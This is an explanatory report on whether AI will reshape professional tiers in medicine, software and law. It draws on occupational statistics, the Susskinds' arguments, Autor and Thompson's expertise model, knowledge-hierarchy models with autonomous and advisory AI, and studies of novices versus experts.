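# Will AI Reshape the Tiers of Expert Employment? Routine Advice, Accountability and the Evidence from Medicine, Software and Law

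## What are the tiers of a profession, and how could AI change them?

An expert tier is a level within a profession, or across linked professions, defined by how difficult the problems are that clients and colleagues trust its members to handle. In medicine, software development and law, people in the lower tiers do most of the routine work and pass on the problems they cannot solve. People in the upper tiers take the hard cases, check the work of those below them and usually earn much more. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much of the routine work. Economists and technology executives disagree about whether the tiers will shrink, move further apart or merge, partly because they are measuring different things.

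### The tiers in medicine, software and law

An American patient with a minor illness may well see a nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with at least a master's degree and an additional state licence. Nurse practitioners take histories, examine patients, order tests and make diagnoses, and in most states they can prescribe drugs, according to *Nurse Anesthetists, Nurse Midwives, and Nurse Practitioners*, a page in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' careers handbook. *Nurse Practitioners*, a list of the occupation's tasks, gives headaches, high blood pressure, urinary infections and skin complaints as ordinary cases. It also includes referring patients to a specialist when a condition is beyond the nurse practitioner's expertise or legal scope of practice.

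General practitioners, who are doctors, see many of the same complaints. *Physicians and Surgeons*, an official careers page from 2012, lists conditions they treat, from sinus infections to broken bones, and notes that they sometimes send patients with more serious conditions to specialists. A specialist knows one field in depth. An anaesthetist, for example, decides with the surgeon how to treat a patient before, during and after an operation. The boundary between nurse practitioners and general practitioners is blurred in practice, but doctors earn much more. In 2024 the median pay was $129,210 for nurse practitioners and at least $239,200 for physicians and surgeons.

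In software the tiers are less formal, since no licence separates junior from senior developers and each employer defines the roles for itself. A junior developer typically gets small, well-specified jobs, such as fixing a known bug, adding a field to a form or writing tests. A senior developer decides how the parts of a system should fit together, reviews the junior's code before it goes live, and works out what to do when the service fails for reasons nobody foresaw.

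Law firms have at least three tiers. Paralegals gather facts, research case law, organise documents and draft contracts and correspondence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*. The careers publisher Vault says they may not give legal advice, appear in court, accept cases or set fees. Associates are qualified lawyers on salary, and they have traditionally spent their first years on document review and drafting. Partners own a share of the firm, bring in clients and decide strategy. The Bureau puts median pay in May 2025 at $62,890 for paralegals and $159,670 for lawyers of all ranks.

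The lowest tier is a stage of training in some of these cases and a career in others. A junior developer becomes a senior by getting better at the job, and an associate may become a partner in much the same way. A nurse practitioner does not become a general practitioner through experience, because that takes a medical degree, and a paralegal normally needs a law degree to practise as a lawyer. So if AI removes entry-level work, a software company loses its source of future seniors, but a hospital that employs fewer nurse practitioners does not lose future surgeons.

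### Why professions have tiers

Expert time is scarce. Richard Susskind, who has worked on AI and law since the 1980s, and his son Daniel, an economist, start from this point in their 2015 book on the professions. In *The Future of the Professions* (Susskind and Susskind, 2018), a paper that summarises the book, they argue that professions exist because no one can know everything, so people turn to others for "practical expertise". The best of this expertise reaches very few people. Sorting problems by difficulty makes expert time go further, because a cardiologist who spent the morning on sore throats would have less time for heart patients. Economists call an organisation that sorts problems this way a knowledge hierarchy.

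Tiers also provide training. Senior lawyers and developers learned much of what they know by doing routine work and having it corrected, and the fees or software features that work produced helped offset the cost of teaching them.

Licences hold the tiers in place. Susskind and Susskind describe a "grand bargain" in which society gives a profession the right, often exclusive, to provide certain services, and the profession in return maintains its body of knowledge. The terms can change without any new technology. American states, for example, have been passing laws that let nurse practitioners do more, which shifts work between tiers.

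Finally, someone must be accountable, meaning that an identifiable person or organisation has to answer for advice and face the legal or professional consequences if it is wrong. A lawyer takes responsibility for a paralegal's work and so has a reason to check it. That checking is a large part of what makes one tier senior to another.

Cheap AI advice makes expertise less scarce, but it does not by itself change licensing laws or relieve lawyers of responsibility for a draft written with AI. It may also make training harder, because juniors practise on the routine work that AI is best suited to do.

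### Codified knowledge, tacit knowledge and AI exposure

One possible reason AI would affect one tier more than another is that the tiers supply different kinds of knowledge. People can learn codified knowledge from texts and written procedures. Examples are the standard dose of a drug, the deadline for filing a claim and the syntax of a programming language. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, and the people who have it cannot fully write it down. A doctor may sense that a patient is sicker than the test results suggest, and a developer may know which part of an old system breaks when anyone changes it.

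Language models learn from text, so they reproduce codified knowledge best. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study of US payroll records, offered this as one possible reason why AI would affect entry-level workers more than older ones. A new graduate has plenty of book-learning but little practice. The August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), described experience-based knowledge as harder for AI to replicate.

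Susskind and Susskind give a reason to doubt that tacit knowledge will always protect experts from automation. In the 1980s they believed that a machine could match an expert only if the expert could explain the method, as a tax lawyer might and a chess champion could not. Then in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by searching up to 330 million moves a second, a method nothing like his. They call the mistaken belief that machines must copy human thinking the "AI fallacy". If they are right, a skill that experts can't explain can still be automated when a machine can reach an equally good result another way and someone can tell that the result is good.

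AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, not a forecast of job losses. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own exposure ratings in August 2026 and explains its method in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. It combined five outside data sources. Three are theoretical, and two of those estimate whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half. The other two record what people actually use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for. The Bureau ranked occupations within each source and took one median rank from the theoretical sources and another from the usage sources. It then used a clustering algorithm to sort 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. TechInformed reported that 206 of them were rated very high.

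The categories are relative, and they do not distinguish work that AI does alone from work in which it helps a person. The theoretical sources also assume AI no better than that of mid-2023, so they understate what current systems can do. Official statistics treat "lawyer" as one occupation, so a first-year associate and a senior partner get the same score. A high score therefore shows that the profession is exposed to AI, but not which ranks are.

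### The case that AI can do routine advice

Routine advice is advice on common problems that established knowledge can usually settle. The best-known argument that machines will come to supply it is in the Susskinds' book. Their main claim, quoted in Bates's (2016) review, is that in the long run society will "neither need nor want professionals to work" as they did in the twentieth century.

The argument starts with breaking jobs into tasks. A lawsuit, for example, consists of research, document review, drafting, negotiation, advocacy and other tasks, though lawyers and doctors tend to think of their work as indivisible. Many of these tasks follow a set process, so a less expert person or a machine can do them. In the public lecture *What will happen when Artificial Intelligence and the Internet meet the Professions?*, Susskind and Susskind (2017) describe a path from craft to standard procedure,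 then to software inside the firm, and finally to an online service that clients use without the firm.

Their first product, a program they co-developed in 1988, is a small example of this. It used the knowledge of the leading expert on a British statute, the Latent Damage Act, to tell users whether the Act applied to them and whether they had run out of time to sue. A larger example is eBay, where by their account an online system resolved 60 million disputes a year without traditional lawyers, 52 million of them without a human mediator.

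Such cases show that tasks can move, but they are weaker evidence about jobs, partly because the Susskinds deliberately looked for people at what they call the vanguard. The eBay dispute system also probably replaced very little legal work, since few quarrels over a parcel would have been worth a lawyer's fee. The Susskinds expected redeployment in the medium run, not mass unemployment. In a short newspaper article they went further, predicting that within decades less-expert people, new types of experts and high-performing systems would replace most professionals.

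In the para-professional model, one of the book's six models for the future, those less-expert people take on work from the tier above. A nurse practitioner with a diagnostic system, for example, does what once required a doctor. This shift benefits the nurse practitioner and threatens the doctor.

By contrast, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. Companies were then using AI mostly to help workers, but Amodei expected them to shift towards having it do the job outright, perhaps within a couple of years. In the article's scenario, managers stop opening new posts, stop filling old ones, and eventually replace existing staff. The article also cites a LinkedIn executive, Aneesh Raman, who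 named junior developers, junior paralegals and first-year law associates as the people whose positions are becoming less secure.

Amodei, whose company sells the technology, gave no model or data for the number. Still, the forecast is specific enough to be proved wrong, and it runs until May 2030. People often misquote it. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a careful 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), gives it as half of white-collar jobs, though Amodei's forecast covered only one tier of them.

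Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* how Amodei's emphasis has since shifted. In January 2026 Amodei warned that AI would displace work from the lower skill levels upwards. In May he suggested that people might do far more of whatever work AI left over, and in June he returned to the prospect of lasting job loss. In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, but conceded that hiring of young workers in roles highly exposed to AI had softened.

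The main reply to both arguments is that clients and the law must be able to hold a person or firm responsible, and an AI system cannot lose a licence or pay damages. On this view, AI may do most of the work, but a professional will still need to sign off on it.

### Numbers, pay and movement

Claims that AI is reshaping a profession may refer to how many people work in each tier, how much they earn, or how they enter a tier and move up from it. These can change separately, and even in opposite directions.

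An imaginary firm has ten juniors and two seniors. Juniors earn $60,000 and stay five years, while seniors earn $150,000 and stay twenty. The firm fills every senior vacancy with a junior who has finished the five years, and the other juniors leave. In this example, AI then starts drafting most of the routine work, the firm's prices fall, and new clients bring in more hard cases. After some years the firm settles at six juniors and six seniors.

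| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 10 | 6 |
| Seniors | 2 | 6 |
| Total staff | 12 | 12 |
| Juniors per senior (the span) | 5 | 1 |
| Average pay | $75,000 | $105,000 |
| Juniors hired per year | 2 | 1.2 |
| Juniors who become seniors | 1 in 20 | 1 in 4 |

Total employment is unchanged. Average pay is up 40 per cent, although nobody has had a pay rise, because seniors make up a larger share of the staff. There are 40 per cent fewer openings for graduates, but those who are hired are five times as likely to reach the top. A newspaper could truthfully report any one of these facts as the effect of AI on the firm.

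Other results are just as possible. The wage bill in the example rises from $900,000 to $1.26 million, so without enough new clients the firm would more likely keep its two seniors and let four juniors go. It could also keep all twelve people and pay juniors less, if AI made them easier to replace. Or it could keep numbers and pay the same but start recruiting its seniors from competitors, which would change only the juniors' prospects of promotion. Any of these changes can produce stratification, a widening of the differences between tiers in numbers, pay or access.

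### "Cuts" as a hypothesis

The evidence up to late 2026 does not show that AI cuts jobs in exposed professions. SIEPR's review found that employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, though more slowly than before. Since 2022 unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no widespread displacement, although the youngest workers in exposed jobs fell behind. Job growth in exposed occupations has also differed by sex. Smith's *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (2026) traced much of this gap to workers without a bachelor's degree.

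Growth does not refute the hypothesis either. A profession that grew by 5 per cent might have grown by 10 per cent without AI. The bottom tier can also shrink while the total grows, just as it shrinks in the imaginary firm while the total stays steady. A fair test needs figures for each tier and a comparison with similar workers whom AI affects less.

Official projections differ by occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts that nurse practitioners will be the fastest-growing US occupation, up 41 per cent between 2025 and 2035, largely because the population is ageing and care is shifting to teams. In its previous round, the Bureau projected that paralegals would gain only 600 jobs in a decade, on a base of 376,200, and named AI as one reason. The Bureau expects jobs for web developers to grow by nearly 4 per cent and jobs for customer service representatives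 to shrink by 5 per cent, although both occupations have very high exposure to AI. It assumes in all these figures that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster.

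## Does automating part of an expert's job make the rest worth more or less?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects jobs for web developers to grow and jobs for customer service representatives to shrink, although both occupations are highly exposed to AI. One possible reason is that the effect of automation depends on which tasks machines take over, as well as how many. David Autor and Neil Thompson modeled this idea in *Expertise* (2025) and tested it on four decades of American data. In their account, pay tends to rise and the number of workers tends to fall when automation removes the easy parts of a job, and the opposite tends to happen when it removes the hard parts.

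### The model

Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Thompson, who directs a technology research lab there, treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks that the same person has to do. Most professionals, for example, file their own travel expenses because only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. The tasks need different amounts of expertise, meaning the ability to do a particular task. Expertise earns extra pay only if it is scarce. Crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but almost any adult could learn to be a crossing guard, and controllers earn nearly four times as much.

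The model also assumes that anyone who can do a hard task can do all the easier ones, but not the reverse. Workers can therefore enter an occupation only if they can do the hardest of its tasks that has not been automated.

In symbols, each worker has a level of expertise *e* between 0 and 1, and each expert task has a difficulty on the same scale. Machines can do every expert task up to difficulty *I*. A worker can enter an occupation whose hardest task has difficulty *φ* if either *e* or *I* is at least *φ*. Suppose *φ* is 0.6 and workers are spread evenly along the scale. Then 40 per cent of them qualify as long as *I* is below 0.6. As *I* rises towards 0.6, machines take over more of the job's easier expert tasks, each worker produces more, and pay rises. When *I* reaches 0.6, machines can do the hardest task too. Only generic tasks such as greeting customers are left, so anyone can do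 the job. Newcomers arrive, and pay drops to the level of other unskilled work.

Pay in such an occupation rises steadily and then drops sharply. Experts who are benefiting from automation may therefore be close to losing their advantage, and they cannot tell this from their pay.

The model also depends on customers buying much more when prices fall. Economists measure this response by the demand elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. Autor and Thompson assume an elasticity above one, so total spending on an occupation's output rises as that output gets cheaper.

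### Losing a quarter of the tasks

Autor gives a simpler example in lecture slides from March 2026, also called *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026). In it, automation takes over 25 per cent of an occupation's tasks, and the results depend on whether those tasks require the most or the least expertise.

| | Hardest quarter automated | Easiest quarter automated |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | Up | Up |
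| Average expertise needed | Down | Up |
| Number of workers | Up | Flat or down |
| Pay | Flat or down | Up |

Suppose a job has eight tasks, with difficulties from 1 to 8. Only 10% of workers can do task 8, while 30% can do task 6. If a machine takes over tasks 7 and 8, the hardest task left is task 6, and three times as many people qualify. Each of them produces more than before, but competition holds down their pay. If the machine takes over tasks 1 and 2 instead, the average difficulty of the work rises from 4.5 to 5.5. The same experts now spend all their time on the harder tasks, so they produce and earn more.

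It is less obvious why the number of workers should fall when the easy tasks go. Autor and Thompson attribute the fall to fewer people qualifying, but task 8 was always part of the job, so the same 10 in 100 can still do it. In their formal model, employment in this case stays constant and falls only relative to occupations that newcomers have just entered. An actual fall must have another cause. Perhaps employers had kept some staff mainly for the easy tasks, or customers did not want much more of the work.

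### Measuring expertise from words

To test the model, Autor and Thompson measured how expert each task is from the wording of official job descriptions. People use a specialised word when the plain alternative would take too long, as economists do with "elasticity", so a word that is rare and appears in only a few subjects is a sign of expertise. "Luminance", for instance, is almost 1,000 times less common than "color". Autor and Thompson scored each task by the average rarity of its words, with a correction for words that most nine- and ten-year-olds know, and scored each occupation by the average of its tasks.

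The scores predict pay. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, a score one standard deviation higher went with about 15 per cent higher pay in 1980 and 19 per cent in 2018. But the measure makes some mistakes. Dental assistants score well above computer scientists, who earn more than twice as much. Among managers, the occupations with higher scores tend to pay less, apparently because descriptions of executives' work use vague, ordinary words such as "prepare plans". The same problem could affect the top tier of a profession, since much of a law partner's work also sounds ordinary when described in writing.

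The job descriptions came from two government catalogues, one from 1977 and one from 2018. An AI model turned each task description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for descriptions with similar meanings. Autor and Thompson counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in 1977. File clerks, for example, lost the task of operating a keypunch machine and gained the task of entering data into a computer. The researchers then compared these changes with pay and employment in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018.

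They found that when an occupation's expertise rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18 per cent relative to other occupations. Few occupations changed that much. For a more realistic rise of a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, the estimates imply about 2 per cent more pay and 5 per cent fewer jobs, so the occupation's wage bill falls. When an occupation's number of tasks grew by 10 per cent, its pay rose by about 3 per cent and its employment by 14 per cent, regardless of how its expertise changed.

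These effects are statistically clear, but changes in expertise on their own account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in pay growth between occupations and 2 per cent of the variation in employment growth.

Autor and Thompson also tried to get closer to cause and effect by looking at routine tasks, the kind computers were best at. They worked out how each occupation's expertise would change if all its routine tasks vanished, and used that to predict changes in pay and employment. Pay moved as the model predicted. The effect on employment was indistinguishable from zero until they dropped four occupations (telephone operators and three kinds of machine operator) in which most jobs had disappeared. Dropping them is reasonable in a test of the model, which assumes that every occupation keeps some work for people, but anyone worried about AI will want to know about exactly these occupations.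 The researchers call their evidence "illustrative rather than definitive".

### Two kinds of clerk

Their main example is a pair of office jobs that looked equally vulnerable to computers in 1980. Both were mostly routine work with records and figures.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks: number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% |
| Accounting clerks: real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
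| Inventory clerks: number | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks: real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Computers took over accounting clerks' filing and arithmetic and left them with the harder problems, such as finding out why two sets of accounts did not match. By contrast, software and handheld scanners took over inventory clerks' tracking and pricing, which had taken some training, and left them to count and shelve the stock. In 1980 inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks, but by 2018 accounting clerks earned nearly 50% more than inventory clerks.

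Other explanations are possible. Autor and Thompson concede that accounting clerks may have lost jobs because businesses needed only so much bookkeeping, rather than because too few people could do it. Online shopping also created a lot of warehouse work, which would have added inventory clerks even if the job had not become easier. But extra demand would normally raise pay, and inventory clerks' pay fell, so it seems likely that easier entry to the job played some part.

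The figures are averages and do not follow individual clerks. If the lowest-paid accounting clerks left, average pay would have risen even if nobody got a raise, as in the imaginary firm described earlier. Autor and Thompson tried to separate the two effects but could not do so with confidence.

### Developers, lawyers and doctors

In their essay *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson apply the model to software and medicine. When AI takes over a senior developer's easier tasks, such as writing standard code, looking up syntax and fixing ordinary bugs, the senior spends more time on design and difficult problems and should earn more. But writing working code is a junior developer's most expert task, so the same tool lowers the skill needed for junior jobs. The model predicts lower starting pay and possibly more jobs at that level, as people with little technical training but a clear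 idea of what they want to build enter the field. So far, the payroll records described earlier suggest the opposite for jobs, with employment weakening among the youngest workers in exposed occupations.

Law firms have a similar structure. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that associates' tasks are generally more exposed to AI than partners' tasks. If AI drafts the memos, it takes over some of the partners' easiest work and some of the associates' hardest. The model then implies that partners would be better paid and fewer, at least relative to the rest of the profession, and that associates would face more competition from cheaper staff.

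The outcome could be different in medicine, because AI can do some of doctors' most expert work. Autor and Thompson think doctors' pay may fall if AI can diagnose complex conditions. Nurse practitioners could take on cases that once needed a doctor, and might earn more. This middle tier would grow and treat patients more cheaply than doctors do, which could particularly help rural areas that struggle to attract specialists.

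Autor had already proposed something like this in 2024, as a way for AI to create better middle-class jobs. He suggested AI could help more people do the "higher-stakes decision-making tasks currently arrogated to elite experts" such as doctors, lawyers and programmers. He had in mind workers with "complementary knowledge", such as nurses, not complete beginners. In his proposal, a less expert person does the hard task with AI's help, whereas in the basic model a machine takes it over.

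Two recent studies estimate how far AI might lower the expertise needed to enter an occupation, and they reach opposite conclusions about inequality. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, had language models rate the expertise that 19,265 tasks require with and without an AI assistant. They found that AI lets many more people enter fairly expert occupations but adds few to the most expert ones, because hardly anyone is close to qualifying for those. The most expert occupations also gain the most productivity, and on balance pay becomes more unequal in their main model.

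Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, found that AI narrows the pay gap. They estimated their model from the careers of Americans who were young in 1979, and allowed AI to make tasks easier as well as faster. In their middle scenario, the ratio of high pay to low pay falls by 24 per cent, or by 15 per cent if less skilled workers adopt AI more slowly. The occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative pay falls furthest, much as with inventory clerks. The skills taught in law degrees are among those that lose value.

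The two studies differ mainly over whether easier entry into an occupation outweighs the extra productivity of people who are already experts. Both rely on language models' ratings of what AI can do, so they are better evidence of how the mechanism might work than of how large the effect will eventually be.

### Licences

The model assumes that people can enter an occupation once they are able to do the work, but in medicine and law ability isn't enough. Suppose a nurse using AI that diagnoses as well as a specialist could safely treat most of the specialist's patients. If the law still reserved those patients for doctors, newcomers couldn't compete for them, which would remove the main downward pressure on doctors' pay. Doctors might even earn more, since each could see more patients. Autor and Thompson recognise this problem and expect "medical guilds" to try to block nurse practitioners.

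Even one of their clearest examples depended partly on avoiding a licensing requirement. Thompson told MIT Sloan, in *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, that satellite navigation had automated taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets, which lowered wages and led to many more drivers. But many of those drivers worked for ride-hailing companies such as Uber, which often recruited people without a traditional taxi licence.

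When workers cannot easily change occupation, those already in an exposed job bear more of the effect. RFBerlin's *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?*, a summary of research on language models and wages, reports that pay changes are then more unequal. Limited mobility can help or hurt licensed workers, because a licence keeps out competitors but requires years of training that are worth little in another profession if demand for the work falls.

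Work can still move between tiers in licensed professions. A law firm can have a paralegal draft a contract with AI, as long as a lawyer supervises and takes responsibility. The paralegal then does part of a lawyer's job without becoming a lawyer, and the firm may need fewer associates as a result. In these professions, the model is therefore probably a better guide to who does the work within a firm or hospital than to who can join the profession. It should apply most directly to software, where employers can hire people without a licence.

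### Tasks that go from both ends

A single AI tool may do both the easiest and the hardest parts of someone's job, as when a doctor uses one program to write up notes and suggest a diagnosis. In the imaginary job with eight tasks, losing tasks 1 and 8 leaves the average difficulty at 4.5, so Autor and Thompson's measure, which uses averages, would show no change in expertise. But the hardest remaining task is now task 7, so more people can do the job and, by the model's logic, pay should come under pressure. The job has also lost a quarter of its tasks, and in the historical data, losing tasks tended to reduce both pay and employment.

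The order in which tasks are automated also matters. Autor and Thompson write that Amazon's software first took over the thinking in warehouse jobs, which made the jobs easier to fill. Amazon is now trying to replace the physical work with robots, and the remaining jobs could become more technical, better paid and scarcer. Researchers who stopped studying these jobs after the software arrived would have misjudged where they were heading.

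### Evidence from an earlier kind of computer

Almost all the automation in Autor and Thompson's data came from machines that needed a programmer to spell out each step, so people kept the tasks that relied on judgement or experience they could not put into words. Accounting clerks benefited because these machines could not do the harder part of their job.

Modern AI learns from examples, without anyone writing down the rules. Autor and Thompson see this as a profound difference because it lets AI acquire tacit knowledge. An accounting clerk who moved on to harder problems in the 1990s could expect to keep that work, but the next AI model may be able to solve the harder problems a developer moves on to now. In chess, teams of people and computers beat computers alone for only a brief period. If professional work follows the same pattern, experts could get the pay rise that the economic model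 predicts and then lose it within a few years.

Autor acknowledges in his slides that the paper "predicts the past". Researchers have since begun to test the idea on AI itself. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey analysed hundreds of millions of job adverts in 39 countries from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs*, adverts fell by an average of 6.1 per cent in highly exposed occupations, and wages rose where AI automated the less skilled parts of the work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which discusses the same research, notes that the wage rise was small.

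That supports the model's prediction about pay, but its prediction about jobs has held up less well. The model predicts that automation that lowers the expertise a job needs will bring in more workers. A review of ways to measure exposure, *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), reports that in Klein Teeselink and Carey's data, only this kind of automation went with job losses. The consulting firm PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) found a similar pattern. It classed 22 per cent of advertised jobs as ones that AI makes more expert, and 52 per cent as ones that AI makes easier to enter. A summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *2026 AI Global Jobs Barometer* (2026), says that the more expert jobs were growing twice as fast and had 42 per cent higher wage growth.

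Job adverts are an imperfect test because they count vacancies rather than people in work. Employers can also stop advertising much faster than workers can retrain. In a version of Hosseini and Lichtinger's model that includes the cost of changing occupation, 80 per cent of the effect of easier entry takes nine years to appear. If the easier jobs have still not grown by the early 2030s, the most likely explanation will be that customers did not want enough extra work at the lower price.

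## Does AI advice help the least expert or the most expert?

Autor and Thompson's model treats each worker separately, but professionals work in teams. A junior who gets stuck asks a senior, so a tool that changes what juniors can do also changes how many seniors a firm needs. Other economic models start from this relationship. When economists apply them to AI, who benefits depends largely on whether AI can do the work by itself or only advise the person doing it.

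### Garicano's knowledge hierarchy

The economist Luis Garicano set out the basic model in 2000. Problems vary in difficulty, and nobody knows how hard one is before trying it. Less knowledgeable people, the "workers", try every problem first and take the ones they can't solve to a more knowledgeable "solver". Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described the solver's job in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

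The model depends on tacit knowledge. If solvers could write down everything they knew, workers could look up the answers and would not need to ask.

Suppose a worker can solve a share *z* of problems alone, and each of the others takes up *h* units of a solver's time, where one unit is all the time a person has. Each worker then needs *h*(1 − *z*) of a solver, and the number of workers one solver can support (the span) is

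*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*))

If *h* is 0.25 and workers solve 60 per cent of problems alone, one solver can support 10 of them. If they solve 80 per cent, they ask half as many questions, and the solver can support 20.

A solver's knowledge improves the results of the whole team. Ten workers who each solve 60 per cent of their problems would solve six out of ten on their own, but 9.5 with the help of someone who can solve 95 per cent. Pay in the model therefore rises more and more steeply towards the top.

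### Adding AI to the hierarchy

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025, *Journal of Political Economy*) adds AI to a version of this model. A person's knowledge is the share of problems they can solve alone, from 0 to 1. Firms can rent computing power to run AI agents, which all have the same level of knowledge. Autonomous AI can do whatever a person with that knowledge can do, as a worker or a solver, while non-autonomous AI can only answer a worker's questions.

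Two important assumptions are that computing power is plentiful compared with human time, and that there is always more worthwhile work than people and machines can do, so everyone has a job.

In their charts, Ide and Talamàs spread people evenly along the knowledge scale and set *h* at 0.5. Their basic AI can solve 42.5 per cent of problems, like an ordinary worker, and their advanced AI can solve 85 per cent, like a solver. The table gives the results of their equations with these values, with each solved problem worth 1.

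| | No AI | Basic autonomous AI | Advanced autonomous AI | Advanced non-autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are solvers | 24% | 47% | 15% | 2% |
| Pay of someone who can solve no problems alone | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Pay of someone who can solve half | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Pay of someone who can solve 85% | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pay of someone who can solve all of them | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.24 |
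| Average pay | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured knowledge on this scale, but they make it easier to see who moves and why.

### When AI does a junior's work

Basic autonomous AI is a cheap substitute for workers. The best solvers stop helping people and supervise AI agents instead, which makes them better off. The remaining human workers now get help from less knowledgeable people, including some who used to be workers. The share of people who are solvers roughly doubles.

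Many people move up, but they do not always earn more. In the example, someone who can solve 55 per cent of problems moves from worker to solver and earns 14 per cent less than before.

The people with the least knowledge lose most clearly. They compete with AI for routine work, and the help they get is worse. But their new solvers are cheaper, so the workers keep a larger share of what the team produces. If basic AI is good enough, this gain outweighs the losses. In the example, that happens once AI can solve about 71 per cent of problems, compared with 76 per cent for the best human workers.

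Ide and Talamàs cite anecdotal evidence from two fields. In investment banks, researchers saw junior analysts grow more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks that had involved the juniors. In a 2022 survey by the legal software company Litera, lawyers working on mergers reported that automated document review had freed juniors for more complex work. Both findings fit their model, in which some juniors move up and the rest lose contact with the best seniors.

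### When AI can answer the hard questions

Advanced autonomous AI also competes with solvers. The least knowledgeable workers take their questions to AI, which is cheaper than a human solver and often better. The weaker solvers go back to routine work, and the share of people in the upper tier falls from 24 to 15 per cent.

The least expert workers gain from cheap, good help. The most expert gain too, because AI agents that rarely get stuck need little supervision. In the example, one expert can support 13 agents, while before AI even the largest teams had eight or nine people. People in the middle lose, and anyone whose knowledge exactly matches the AI's is always worse off, whatever that level is, because employers can get the same knowledge for the price of computing power. An expert at the 85 per cent level earns almost 50 per cent more when basic AI arrives, but if AI then reaches 85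 per cent, the expert's pay falls to 15 per cent below its original level.

### When AI can only advise

Non-autonomous AI cannot produce anything without a person. Because there is more computing power than people can use, competition pushes the price of its advice to zero. Anyone who takes the free advice solves 85 per cent of problems, however little they knew before, so a complete beginner earns as much as someone who could have solved half the problems alone.

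Human solvers now compete with free AI advice, and most of them become workers. The most knowledgeable people may gain or lose compared with a world without AI, but they always earn less than they would with autonomous AI, which could also do their routine work.

The fall to 2 per cent probably overstates the effect in a real profession. The model lets a worker ask for help only once, either from AI or from a person. In a law firm, an associate can ask AI first and then take any unsolved problems to a partner. Ide and Talamàs note that such an extra layer could let top experts support more people and earn more, though they would still do better with autonomous AI.

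### Output against equality

A regulator that stops AI from working by itself therefore faces a trade-off. Ide and Talamàs find that total output is always higher with autonomous AI, but so is inequality in pay. With advanced AI in the example, the best-paid person earns 4.7 times as much as the worst-paid if AI is autonomous, and 1.5 times as much if it is not. Rules that require a human to review AI's work would move a profession's pay ratio some way towards the lower figure.

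Much of the extra output from allowing AI autonomy comes from agents working without any people, and it goes to the owners of the computing power. In the example with advanced AI, limiting autonomy reduces total output but raises average human pay from 0.71 to 0.87. With basic AI, the same limit lowers average pay from 0.76 to 0.70, because free advice from a mediocre AI is worth less than a cheap AI assistant. The case for limiting autonomy to protect wages therefore gets stronger as AI improves.

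Governments could instead allow autonomous AI and tax the owners of the computing power. The model does not cover taxes, ownership, or the harm that AI may do when nobody is checking it.

### Why studies disagree about novices and experts

Many early experiments found that AI helped novices most. In *Generative AI at Work*, published in 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that gave them an AI assistant, built on a version of GPT-3, that suggested replies during live chats. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. Agents with access resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality, while the most skilled became slightly faster but the quality of their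 work fell slightly.

Other studies found that AI favoured more senior workers. Ide and Talamàs cite Berger and colleagues' study of job adverts, which found that American employers advertised fewer entry-level office jobs and more executive ones after ChatGPT's release.

Ide and Talamàs argue that these results are compatible because AI was used differently in each case. The support agents had a co-pilot, which in their model helps the least knowledgeable most. Employers who cut entry-level posts may have seen AI as a replacement for junior staff, which is how basic autonomous AI works in the model. If so, experiments with AI assistants are weak evidence about what happens when AI does the job itself.

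Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI mentor that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp, and gave the rest a standard business guide. With the mentor, owners who had been doing well before the experiment improved their results by just over 15 per cent, while those who had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse. The explanation above does not cover this result, because it implies that weaker owners should gain most from a tool that only advises.

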